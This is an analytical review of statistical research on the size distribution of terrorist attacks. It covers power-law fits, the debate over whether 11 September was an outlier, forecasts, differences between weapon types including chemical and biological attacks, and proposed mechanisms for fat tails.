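An outlier is an observation too extreme to have plausibly come from the same distribution as the others. Clauset and Woodard suggest treating an event as an outlier if the chance of one at least that large is below 1 per cent, and all their estimates for the whole record are well above that. If a model is correct, this chance, calculated for the largest event in a record, is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so 11 or 35 per cent is unremarkable. Clauset and Woodard reached a similar estimate using only attacks from before 11 September 2001.

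They also suggest that the political and social processes behind very large attacks may not differ fundamentally from those behind small ones. The test shows only that the size of the 11 September attack is compatible with the curve. An attack with an unusual cause could be compatible with it too, so the test can't establish that the processes are similar.

The result applies to the whole world over forty years, so it does not mean that anyone could have predicted the place, date, attackers or method of this attack. JASON compares this to earthquakes. Nobody can yet predict a particular earthquake, but the frequency of small ones helps seismologists estimate the risk of large ones, and engineers use those estimates in building codes.

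JASON used the same distinction against Nassim Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* treats the attack as fundamentally unpredictable. JASON wrote that an attack of that size would have seemed impossible to an analyst who assumed a normal distribution, but not to one who used a power law. It still agreed with Taleb that planners shouldn't rely too heavily on models of past data.

### Does a ten-death attack tell us about a 3,000-death attack?

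*Annals of Applied Statistics* published Clauset and Woodard's paper with six responses, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) introduced the exchange and noted how sensitive the results were to the choice of model.

Reich and Porter (2013) showed this most clearly. They replaced the power law with the generalised Pareto distribution, which Ross and Markwick later used and which can also have a thin tail. Like Clauset and Woodard, they left out the New York attack. They then raised the starting point of the fit.

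| Fit starts above | Attacks in the fit | Extreme-value index, ξ | Chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 3.1–18.3% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0–7.1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

They read a standard diagnostic plot as suggesting that 10 deaths was too low a starting point for this distribution and that 100 was high enough. With a starting point of 100, the New York attack is an outlier. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Thunderstorm data would be a poor guide to tropical storms, and they similarly doubt that 853 terrorist attacks are comparable to 11 September.

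Mohler (2013) found a similar bend among attacks with explosives. The power law fitted the middle of the tail but not the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks. When he let α change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of an attack with 2,749 deaths fell from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent. He chose the break by eye, and the evidence for it was modest (p = 0.07).

He also identified a weakness in choosing x_min to minimise the widest gap between the observed and predicted shares of attacks. If a curve starting at 10 deaths predicts that 4 per cent of tail attacks kill more than 100 people, and the observed share is smaller, the gap for those attacks can't exceed 4 percentage points. The method can therefore pick a curve that fits medium-sized attacks well but the largest ones badly.

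Schoenberg (2013) proposed another candidate, the tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially. It fits some records of earthquakes and wildfires slightly better than a plain power law. He didn't fit it to terrorist attacks but thought it might make 11 September an outlier.

In their reply, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard warned that flexible curves can overfit by following chance features of the data. The risk grows as a higher starting point leaves fewer attacks to fit. They also argued that the power law deserves some priority because it was the only curve with a published mechanism that could produce large terrorist attacks. This second argument is weaker than the first because, as Clauset and Woodard acknowledged, researchers had not established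 that any of the proposed mechanisms was correct.

Reich and Porter's near-zero estimate at their highest starting point is also too confident because it leaves out the New York attack. Leaving it out barely changes a fit to 994 attacks, but removes the only attack with more than about 500 deaths from a fit to the 33 largest. If the true tail is fat, removing its largest member makes it look thinner, especially when few attacks remain. But their result at a starting point of 50 deaths, which uses 102 attacks, is harder to dismiss. It means that the conclusion of "not an outlier" depends on assuming that attacks with 10 or 20 deaths are informative about attacks with thousands.

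The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial records for which they knew the true answer. A 90 per cent interval should contain that answer in 90 per cent of trials, and in four of their six set-ups it roughly did. The figure was only 71 per cent when the data followed a generalised Pareto distribution, where the method tended to set x_min too low and make the tail too fat. It was 64 per cent when the records combined real small attacks with an artificial power-law tail. Each of those combined records had only 1,000 attacks, with roughly 75 in the tail, whereas the real record has 994 in the tail, so its intervals may be more reliable than the 64 per cent figure suggests.

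### Independence and change over time

The method treats each attack's death toll as an independent draw from a distribution that stays the same for forty years. Clauset and Woodard justified this partly by how well a power law fit the data. Schoenberg objected that death tolls could follow a power law whether or not they were independent, so the fit isn't evidence of independence.

Clauset and Woodard replied that their framework doesn't require independence and that a more detailed model could include correlations between attacks. Clustering in time also has a limited effect on the historical estimate, because that estimate takes the total number of attacks as given. Clustering of very deadly attacks would matter more. Ross and Markwick later found that clusters of attacks differ little in severity, which is somewhat reassuring.

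The assumption of a constant distribution is harder to defend. Gill (2013) noted that home-grown terrorism had declined sharply in Western Europe since the end of groups such as the Provisional IRA, while attacks linked to Chechnya had become regular after the Soviet Union collapsed. He suggested that the two clusters of x_min values, at 4–5 and 9–10 deaths, might reflect two or more eras of terrorism. Clauset and Woodard suspected a mixture of different kinds of attack. In either case, the worldwide α would be an average over several distributions and would change if the mix did.

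White (2013) used the assassinations of American presidents to show how forecasts based on past frequency can fail. None had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on past frequency would have expected none in the next forty years. Three were killed between 1865 and 1901. Extrapolating from those years would then have predicted about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

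White also noted that the time scale affects how people interpret such numbers. A chance of 11 to 35 per cent over forty years sounds ominous, but the same risk expressed per day is roughly 1 in 100,000, which sounds negligible.

### Forecasts of another attack

*Global terrorism follows a power law* (Physics World, February 2005) quotes Clauset and Young as expecting another attack at least as severe as 11 September "within the next seven years", provided that α and the frequency of attacks stayed the same. *Global patterns in terrorism* (2005), a post announcing their work, claims more broadly that history would let them predict with some confidence the time until the next catastrophic attack.

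The seven years ended in early 2012 without an attack of that size. Even if the forecast was correct and such attacks happened every seven years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven years was 37 per cent. The forecast counted injuries as well as deaths. By that measure, Clauset and Young's record contained three attacks of at least that size in 37 years: Tokyo in 1995, Nairobi in 1998 and New York in 2001. That is about one every 12 years. The forecast wait was shorter, presumably because attacks had become more frequent by 2004.

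In 2009, JASON forecast a much lower probability, about 7 per cent for the following decade. It assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year, the average since 1968, whereas Clauset and Woodard considered three possible rates for 2012–2021. The lowest was close to the average for 1998–2002, and the middle one was the level of 2007.

| Curve | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
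| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

If there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law gives a higher chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September in one decade than in the previous forty years, because the decade would contain 20,000 deadly attacks, compared with 13,274 in the whole RAND-MIPT record.

Mohler observed that the forecasts range from 4 to 94 per cent mostly because the number of future attacks was unknown. He tried to narrow the range by modelling the rate of attacks in the GTD, which he assumed fluctuates but tends to return to its average. His model predicted that there would probably be between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over 2012–2021. Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario implies about 1,650, so he judged it the most likely of their three scenarios.

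All these forecasts assume that efforts to prevent attacks remain about as effective as before. Schoenberg pointed out that people's responses to a forecast could also make it more or less likely to come true. A government that strengthened airport security because of a 46 per cent forecast might prevent the attack, and the forecast would then look wrong.

### The deadliest attacks since 2007

Five large attacks between 2014 and 2023 each killed fewer than 2,749 people, even on the highest estimates. In June 2014, Islamic State fighters killed between about 1,100 and 1,700 Iraqi air force cadets and soldiers captured near Camp Speicher, outside Tikrit. The same month, they shot about 600 inmates of Badush prison, near Mosul. Estimates of the toll from Boko Haram's attack on Baga, Nigeria, in January 2015 range from 150 to 2,000. A truck bomb in Mogadishu, Somalia, killed nearly 600 people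 in October 2017. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel.

The rank of the 7 October 2023 attacks depends on the counting rules. The attackers struck many towns, villages and military posts, as well as the Nova music festival, where they killed more than 360 people. RAND-MIPT defines an event as an attack on one target in one city on one day. Under that rule, the attacks would count as dozens of events, and the festival would rank below the 2007 Sinjar bombing. A database that combines coordinated attacks on the same day would record one event with about 1,200 deaths, more than twice as many as at Sinjar.

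Camp Speicher may not count as a single terrorist attack, because the victims were captured soldiers and were killed at several sites. Schoenberg noted that the line between terrorism and war depends partly on political perspective, and Gill thought that some events in RAND-MIPT would be better described as war crimes. The death toll from the Islamic State group's killings of Yazidis around Sinjar from August 2014 may have been higher than that of any attack listed here, but those killings took place in many villages over several days. An analyst who counted them as one event could judge the forecasts differently.

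The RAND record ends in 2009 and the 2021 edition of the GTD ends in June 2020, so neither covers the whole forecast period or includes the 7 October 2023 attack.

If we count attacks by target and day, none from 2012 to 2021 was as deadly as the one on New York. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of such a decade was 54 per cent under the power law and 81 per cent under the log-normal, so the evidence favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1. It favours the idea that such attacks had become impossible over the power law by less than 2 to 1. At the same rate of attacks, the chance of going without an attack that deadly would fall to 5 per cent after about 48 years under the power law and about 140 years under the log-normal.

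The actual number of attacks may have been higher. The GTD had recorded over 104,000 attacks up to 2011, according to Gill, and more than 200,000 up to June 2020, according to START, which implies roughly 11,000 a year in between. If 39 per cent of them were deadly, as in the GTD's earlier years, there were about 4,400 deadly attacks a year. At that rate, the forecasts would rise to about 74 per cent for the power law and 38 per cent for the log-normal, and the absence of such an attack would favour the log-normal by about 2.4 to 1. The forecasts and the ratio are probably too high, because Clauset and Woodard based their scenarios on RAND-MIPT, which counts attacks more narrowly.

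The power law can also be checked against somewhat smaller attacks. With α = 2.4 and 2,000 deadly attacks a year, it predicts 2.6 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths in a decade. Between one and three occurred in 2012–2021, depending on whether the highest estimate of deaths at Baga is accepted and whether the killings of Yazidis count as a single attack. Even a count of one would be unsurprising, since the power law gives a 27 per cent chance of one or none.

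## How do the tails differ between weapon types?

When size is measured by casualties rather than deaths, chemical and biological attacks have the fattest fitted tail of any weapon type, with α at 1.5. Attacks with explosives and knives have the thinnest, with α a little above 2.5. The chemical and biological figure comes from only 19 attacks. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 or 13 people, accounts for 96 per cent of the casualties in those attacks. When size is measured by deaths, explosives have been by far the most likely weapon in an attack on the scale of 11 September, and there is too little data on biological attacks to fit any curve.

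### Exponents by weapon

Clauset and colleagues (2007) sorted the 10,878 attacks in RAND-MIPT that killed or injured anyone into six weapon types and fitted a power law to each. The "other" type covers unconventional and unknown weapons, including the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. Sizes in the table are in casualties, and the last column is calculated from α.

| Weapon | Attacks | Attacks in the tail | α | x_min | Largest attack | Attacks 10 times as large |
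|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 19 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 1 | 5,012 | 3 times rarer |
| Fire | 133 | 85 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 2 | 1,200 | 8 times rarer |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 189 | 2.17 ± 0.09 | 5 | 5,010 | 15 times rarer |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 744 | 2.37 ± 0.05 | 5 | 1,058 | 23 times rarer |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 412 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 49 | 5,213 | 33 times rarer |
| Knives | 254 | 52 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 3 | 107 | 40 times rarer |

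The differences between weapon types widen as attacks get larger. If α were 1.5, 100 of every 1,000 attacks with at least 100 casualties would reach 10,000 casualties. The number would be about 16 with the exponent for fire, about two with the exponent for firearms, and about one with the exponent for explosives.

For chemical or biological attacks and for fire, α is below 2, so the average depends heavily on the largest attack. Fire is borderline, with an α only one standard error below 2. The 133 fire attacks average 17 casualties, but one attack with 1,200 accounts for more than half of the total. The attack on New York also accounts for more than half of the casualties in the "other" class, even though that class has an α above 2. The largest explosive attack accounts for 6 per cent of the casualties from explosives.

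Some of the differences between weapons' exponents are too small to mean much. The exponents for firearms and explosives differ by less than two standard errors, and the one for knives is too uncertain to distinguish from either. The exponent for fire differs from those for firearms and explosives by more than four standard errors. The exponent for chemical or biological attacks differs from the one for explosives by nearly five standard errors, but from the one for fire by less than two.

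Explosives are the only weapon type whose tail starts at a high casualty count. Below about 49 casualties, the frequency of attacks falls much more slowly than the fitted curve. Clauset and colleagues wondered whether suicide bombings caused this, because they average 41 casualties, compared with 14 for other bombings. Excluding the 692 suicide attacks didn't remove the discrepancy, and it changed α, which measures the tail's steepness, only from 2.52 to 2.55. A delivery method that nearly triples the average toll can therefore leave the tail's steepness almost unchanged.

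The bend for explosive attacks also grew over time. The tail started between 2 and 20 casualties in each of the first three decades, and at 49 in the last. The paper suggests that changes in explosives technology may be the reason, but it does not test this.

### From exponents to numbers of attacks

How many large attacks to expect depends on how many attacks there are and on where the tail starts, as well as on α. Under a fitted power law, the expected number of attacks of size x or more is

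N(x) = n_tail × (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

where n_tail is the number of attacks in the tail. Applying this formula to the 2007 fits gives the following numbers for the whole record, from 1968 to June 2006. They are arithmetic on the published fits, and Clauset and colleagues did not report them.

| Weapon | At least 100 casualties | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 139 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
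| Firearms | 12 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Other or unknown | 6 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Fire | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Chemical or biological | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Knives | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Explosives account for most of the expected attacks with 1,000 or more casualties, despite their thin tail, because explosive attacks are so common. Together, the six curves predict about six attacks of that size. The record contains at least five: Nairobi, Tokyo, New York, the fire with 1,200 casualties and a firearms attack with 1,058.

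Chemical or biological attacks rank first only in the last column, and no attack in the record is that large. Any estimate of which weapon is most likely to cause 10,000 casualties therefore has to rely on the tail exponent of 1.5.

### The Tokyo subway attack

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on underground trains during the morning rush hour. RAND-MIPT records 5,012 casualties from the attack. The 19 chemical or biological attacks in the database average 274 casualties each, or about 5,208 in total, so the other 18 caused only about 196, or about 11 each.

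Clauset and colleagues doubted the Tokyo count, citing earlier work by Bogen and Jones, but they still used the count in the fit and didn't offer a better one. The count depends heavily on who is classed as injured. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected, and separately lists the more than 5,000 people who sought help. The first three groups total 1,046, about a fifth of the RAND-MIPT figure.

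Other totals are higher than Byers's 1,046. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* quotes Tokyo police figures of 13 people killed and 6,226 who filed an injury report. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) gives the GTD figure of 5,500 injured. The people beyond Byers's count had mild symptoms or none, and these totals don't separate the mildly poisoned from people who went to hospital frightened but unharmed.

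*Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* gives a partial count for the day of the attack, when three hospitals treated 920 survivors, 749 of them at St Luke's. Of the 920, 164 were medical staff or rescuers.

START appears to use a much lower injury figure for Tokyo than the GTD's in its specialised database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed that database in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*. Among the ten countries with the most events, Iraq had the highest average, at 46.74 injuries per event. Japan, also among the ten, had 40 events, so its total can't exceed about 1,870 injuries, and the figure for Tokyo must be lower still.

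Nerve agents tend to injure many more people than they kill. With sarin, the dose that constricts the pupils of half the people exposed is less than a twentieth of the dose that kills half of them. A cloud that kills a few people near the source can therefore cause symptoms in many others.

The three attacks with the most casualties in RAND-MIPT had similar casualty counts but very different numbers of deaths. Nairobi had 5,213 casualties and at least 213 deaths, New York had 5,010 casualties and 2,749 deaths, and Tokyo had 5,012 casualties and 12 deaths. The tail in the fit to deaths for all weapons together starts at 12 deaths, so Tokyo would be among the smallest attacks in it.

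### What the exponent of 1.5 rests on

Correcting the Tokyo count from 5,012 to 1,046 would raise the exponent α only from 1.50 to about 1.52, and leaving Tokyo out would raise it to about 1.6. The wrong count matters more for the average and the size of the largest event than for the exponent, which has a different weakness.

The 18 other attacks had 196 casualties in total, so at most three of them had 49 or more. Nearly all the information in the fit therefore comes from attacks with fewer than 49 casualties, which the fit for explosives excludes. In that range the two weapon types look similar. Of the explosive attacks with any casualties, 8.5 per cent had at least 49. For chemical or biological attacks, the share was between one and four out of 19, or 5 to 21 per cent. A power law from one casualty to 49 would need an α of about 1.6 to match the explosive attacks, which is close to the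 exponent for chemical and biological attacks when Tokyo is excluded.

Comparing 1.5 with 2.52 therefore mostly means comparing small chemical attacks with large bombings. There have been enough large explosive attacks to show that their curve steepens, but 19 chemical and biological attacks are too few to tell whether theirs does the same.

The Tokyo attack is still some evidence of a real difference. If chemical and biological attacks followed the same distribution as explosive ones, the chance that at least one of 19 attacks would reach 5,012 casualties would be about 1 in 700. For 1,046 casualties, it would be about 1 in 65. These odds apply only to casualties, and they somewhat overstate the evidence because anyone who tests this group of weapons already knows about Tokyo.

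The RAND-MIPT database seems to have missed at least one important attack. On 27 June 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members drove a converted refrigerator truck into a residential district of Matsumoto and released a cloud of sarin. According to *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson 1999), they chose the neighbourhood because three judges hearing a lawsuit lived there. The study of survivors puts the toll at 8 dead and about 660 injured, while the review of prehospital care cites 7 dead and 272 people treated on the day. Both totals exceed the 196 casualties that RAND-MIPT records for all attacks except Tokyo combined. Adding Matsumoto with 668 casualties would lower α to roughly 1.45.

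### Where the curves cross

A fatter tail means that chemical or biological attacks must eventually outnumber explosive ones, provided that both fitted curves hold at larger sizes. The crossover is the size at which the two expected numbers are equal:

19 × x^−0.5 = 412 × (x / 49)^−1.52

Collecting the powers of x on one side gives

x^1.02 = (412 / 19) × 49^1.52

and x is about 6,700 casualties. Below that size, the fits predict more explosive attacks, and above it, more chemical or biological ones. This too is arithmetic on the published fits, which Clauset and colleagues did not carry out.

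The answer is extremely sensitive to the exponent for chemical and biological attacks. The table shows the answer when that exponent is one standard error higher or lower and everything else stays fixed. The last column uses the same whole-number formula as the published fits.

| α for chemical or biological attacks | Crossover, simple formula | Crossover, whole-number formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1,600 casualties | 1,800 casualties |
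| 1.5 | 6,700 casualties | 8,600 casualties |
| 1.7 | 58,000 casualties | 88,000 casualties |

The simple estimate of the crossover ranges from about 560 to about 2 million casualties within two standard errors, the usual 95 per cent range. The uncertainty in the exponent for explosives matters much less. Moving that exponent by one standard error in either direction only shifts the crossover to between about 4,900 and 9,700 casualties.

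The simple estimate also depends on which attacks the database includes. Without the Tokyo attack, it rises to roughly 20,000. If RAND-MIPT had missed as many chemical and biological attacks as it recorded, and the missing ones were of similar sizes, it would fall to about 3,400. The bend that Mohler found among the deadliest explosive attacks would also lower the estimate, if casualties show the same bend as deaths.

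The central estimate puts the crossover at 6,700 casualties, more than in any attack in the record. At that size, each curve predicts about 0.23 attacks in 38 years, or roughly one every 165 years, so the crossover would be very hard to confirm by observation. The estimate depends on extending both curves past the data, which raises separate questions about ceilings and contagious agents that a later section covers.

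### Probabilities by deaths

Clauset and Woodard adapted their resampling method to estimate how likely each weapon type was to produce an attack with at least 2,749 deaths between 1968 and 2007. In each resampled record, they fitted a separate power law to each weapon type, then simulated 1,000 histories from those fits. A weapon type's estimated probability is the share of histories in which it produced at least one such attack.

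| Weapon | Chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
| Other or unknown | 5.5% | 0–24% |
| Chemical or biological | 2.3% | 0–8.5% |
| Knives | 0.9% | 0.1–2.1% |

The "other" class includes the attack that killed 2,749 people, but the method removes that attack before fitting. The 5.5 per cent estimate therefore comes from the remaining attacks with unconventional or unknown weapons, and would be a poor guide to the danger from hijacked airliners.

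Chemical or biological attacks come fifth out of six. Clauset and Woodard attribute this to the rarity of these attacks at every size, which they say outweighs their fatter tail. In the 2007 data, explosive attacks outnumbered chemical or biological ones by 256 to 1, but the estimated probability of an attack that kills thousands is only about 16 times higher for explosives. On these estimates, each chemical or biological attack was therefore more than ten times as likely as a bombing to kill thousands.

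The intervals allow only a rough ranking. Explosives fairly clearly rank above chemical or biological attacks, because the lower end of the interval for explosives, 17 per cent, is well above the upper end for chemical or biological attacks, 8.5 per cent. The intervals for fire, firearms and other weapons overlap too much to rank them.

The gap between weapon types is much larger for deaths than for casualties. On the 2007 casualty fits, attacks with at least 2,749 casualties should be about two and a half times as common with explosives as with chemical or biological weapons. For attacks with at least 2,749 deaths, the probabilities differ by a factor of 16. The two studies used somewhat different records and methods, but most of the change probably comes from attacks like the Tokyo sarin attack, which injure hundreds of people for each one they kill. Clauset and Woodard don't publish exponents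 for deaths by weapon, so we can't calculate a crossover for deaths to compare with the one at 6,700 casualties. If there is one, it is likely to be far above 2,749 deaths.

They also warn against reading these percentages as forecasts. The estimates assume that attackers will keep choosing weapons in the same proportions as before, but a new technology might change the number of chemical or biological attacks.

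### Newer records of chemical and biological attacks

Later databases contain many more cases than the 19 in RAND-MIPT, and some separate chemical from biological attacks, but they differ in what they include. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of 517 CBRN events from 1990 to 2017. These events include failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks, according to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*.

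START's current database, which appears to be POICN's successor, had grown to 593 events by 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, classes 284 of them as attacks or attempted attacks, so more than half never reached the attempt stage.

| Study | Database and period | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues, 2021 | GTD, 1970–2018, attacks | 347 attacks, 921 deaths | 31 attacks, 9 deaths |
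| Tin and colleagues, 2023 | START, 1990–2020, attacks and plots | 434 events, 965 deaths | 123 events, 19 deaths |
| Binder, 2025 | START, 1990–2024, attacks and attempts | about 237 attacks | 28 attacks |

The rows overlap heavily, so they shouldn't be added together. In the 2023 study, an event that involved two kinds of agent appears in both columns.

In the GTD, chemical attacks killed an average of 2.7 people each, and biological attacks killed 0.3. More than 90% of these attacks were chemical. If the 19 attacks in RAND-MIPT had the same mix, only one or two were biological, so the exponent of 1.5 describes chemical attacks almost entirely and provides little evidence about how deaths from biological attacks are distributed.

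CBRN attacks make up less than 0.3 per cent of attacks in the GTD. Twelve were radiological and had no recorded casualties, and none were nuclear.

#### Chemical attacks

The GTD lists 5,500 people injured in the Tokyo attack, which is 41 per cent of everyone it lists as injured in chemical attacks since 1970. The attack caused only 12 or 13 of the 921 deaths. Most of the deaths occurred in attacks that attracted much less attention. Among the ten countries with the most events in START's data for 1990–2020, Cambodia had the most deaths per event, at 12.

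Even the death totals are uncertain. Tin and colleagues counted 980 deaths across all CBRN events from 1990 to 2020, but Binder counted only 546 for the longer period to 2024. Binder includes only people known to have died from CBRN effects, while the earlier total may include people killed by other weapons in the same attacks. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers used explosive devices to spread the chemical in 73 of 353 incidents in the GTD. In such attacks, the blast may well kill more people than the chemical does. Binder's total is probably too low, however, because 28 attacks have no usable death count.

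Binder links the main waves of attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 per cent of the 284 attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. We can learn less about the tail from a few hundred attacks by a few organisations than from the same number by independent attackers, because one group's attacks share skills, suppliers and targets.

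The number of attacks has also fallen. Castro-Delgado and colleagues count 32 chemical incidents in 2016, the peak year, and three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. In START's database, 2017 was the last year with more than ten CBRN events of any kind, and all the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia.

#### Biological attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with money, laboratories and trained scientists, tried both chemical and biological weapons. Its sarin attacks killed about 20 people. In the early 1990s, its members also tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. The anthrax they sprayed from a building in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines, which is nearly harmless to people. The comparison between the two weapon types is useful because the same organisation ran both programmes.

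The anthrax letters sent in the United States in autumn 2001, the best-known fatal biological attack, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, which would fit Binder's observation that sophisticated biological attacks are extremely uncommon and have involved insiders. The letters also caused far more disruption than their death toll would suggest. According to Tin and colleagues, American federal spending on biodefence was nearly 11 times as high thirteen years later.

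Anthrax was used or suspected in 20 of the 31 biological attacks in the GTD, followed by salmonella in five and ricin in three. The anthrax letters probably account for most of the nine deaths. Most of the 806 injuries probably come from a single campaign in 1984, when members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing no one. As with the Tokyo attack, one event accounts for nearly all the injuries but few or none of the deaths.

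Recent biological cases have mostly involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and cannot spread from person to person. Binder found no attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used any other kind of biological agent.

Nine deaths are too few to fit a meaningful tail for biological attacks. If future attacks resemble past ones, the record does set a weak upper limit on the risk of mass casualties. None of the 31 biological attacks in the GTD killed more than nine people, but that result would still have a 5 per cent chance if 9 per cent of such attacks were capable of killing hundreds or thousands. The low toll so far is therefore compatible with a substantial risk per attack. The record is even less informative about contagious agents, because almost none of the 31 attacks involved a disease that passes easily from person to person.

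## What could produce a fat tail in attack sizes?

Nobody has established why a few attacks are so much deadlier than the rest. One proposal is that longer planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives authorities more time to stop it. Another is that armed groups merge and break up in a way that leaves a few very large ones. A fat tail can also come from pooling attacks that differ in weapon, target and place. Each of these can produce an α near 2.4, so we can't tell from the exponent alone which is right.

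### Planning time

Clauset and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the tail comes from a race between attackers and the state. Suppose that the potential severity of an attack, x, grows exponentially with the time t that attackers spend planning it:

x = e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth. Suppose also that at every stage there is a small, constant chance that the police arrest the planners or that the planners give up. The share of plots that survive for a time t is then e^(−κt), where κ is the rate at which plots fail. If planners aim for short and long preparations equally often, the share of completed attacks that took at least t to plan is also e^(−κt). An attack of size x takes ln x / λ to plan, so

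P(X ≥ x) = e^(−κ ln x / λ) = x^(−κ/λ)

This is a power law. Its exponent on the left-hand form is −(α − 1), which gives

α = 1 + κ/λ

The published formula is α = 1 − κ/λ, with one of the two rates negative. The 2007 paper describes κ as the growth of severity and λ as the loss of plots, but the algebra only makes sense if these meanings are swapped, as above. Under the paper's definitions, faster growth in a weapon's potential severity would produce a thinner tail. The corrected reading also fits the paper's argument that states and terrorists are roughly evenly matched, with states slightly ahead, which makes κ a little larger than λ in magnitude and α a little above 2.

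An α of 2.4 means that κ, the rate at which plots fail, is 1.4 times λ, the rate at which potential severity grows. 62 per cent of the remaining plots then fail each time potential severity doubles, and 96 per cent fail each time it grows tenfold. The model lets α vary by weapon. To produce the exponent of 1.5 for casualties from chemical or biological attacks, potential severity would have to grow twice as fast as plots fail.

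Exponential growth in severity with planning time is a strong assumption. Clauset and colleagues justify it by supposing that the severity gained from further planning rises in proportion to the time already spent. Taken literally, that makes severity grow with the square of time, and the share of attacks of size x or more becomes e^(−κ√(x/c)), where c is a constant. That curve is a stretched exponential, one of the alternatives to the power law that the attack data can't rule out. The model also assumes that severity stops growing at a limit set by the weapon, the target or the attackers' resources, so the power law would end there.

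As evidence, the paper contrasts the 11 September attacks, which al-Qaeda is believed to have been planning since 1996, with the copycat attempt on the London Underground on 21 July 2005, when none of the four main charges exploded. These cases fit the model, but two chosen examples can't show that severity rises exponentially with planning time.

### Groups that merge and break up

In *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* (2005), Johnson, Spagat and colleagues instead adapted a model of herd behaviour among stock-market traders. *Nature* published a version in 2009. Gilbert's *Modellers claim wars are predictable* (2009) contrasted that version's claim of a common pattern with the view of many social scientists and soldiers that understanding an insurgency requires knowing its local politics and geography.

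Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, generalised the model and set out its assumptions:

1. A large pool of N people is inclined towards terrorism. New recruits immediately replace anyone who leaves, dies or goes to prison.
2. These people form cells of any size, including one.
3. Any two cells can merge. If they have k and m members, they merge at a rate proportional to (km)^a. Clauset and Wiegel set a at about 1, because there are k × m possible personal ties between the two cells.
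4. Cells sometimes break up completely into single individuals.
5. Cells of every size attack equally often, and the severity of an attack is proportional to the size of the cell.

Eventually the number of cells of each size, n_k, settles down. New cells of size k then form as fast as old ones disappear:

½ Σ (ij)^a n_i n_j = k^a n_k Σ j^a n_j + break-ups

The sum on the left covers every pair of sizes i and j that add up to k, and the one on the right covers all sizes. Mergers depend on pairs of cells, so they grow with N², while break-ups grow only with N. In a large pool, the break-up term therefore becomes negligible. Solving the rest shows that k^a n_k falls as k^(−3/2), so n_k falls as k^(−(a + 3/2)). Severity is proportional to cell size, so attacks have the same exponent:

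α = a + 3/2

With a = 1, α is 2.5. In a pool of 10,000 people, about 5,000 would be on their own at any time. The rest would include roughly 625 pairs, 55 cells of five and two cells of 100 or more.

Because the exponent doesn't depend on how cells break up, Clauset and Wiegel suggest that breaking up cells may not reduce the severity of attacks in the long run, unless governments also shrink the pool of recruits. Preventing mergers might do more. But their appendix gives a maximum cell size, above which the model has practically no cells. If the rate of break-up is proportional to cell size, doubling that rate cuts the maximum to a quarter. They treat the maximum as a mathematical artefact, although it could matter for the very largest attacks if the pool of recruits is small.

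The assumption that severity is proportional to cell size is the least believable. If it were true, the attack on New York would have needed 2,749 times as many people as a shooting with one victim, but ten hijackers carried it out. Counting the planners and financiers would narrow the gap but would not come close to closing it.

Groups of different sizes also don't seem to attack equally often. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found that organisations attack more frequently as they grow and gain experience. If cells also attacked more often as they grew, at a rate proportional to their size, α would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. Clauset and Wiegel point out that a different merging rule could compensate by producing fewer large cells, but that rule would be another untested assumption.

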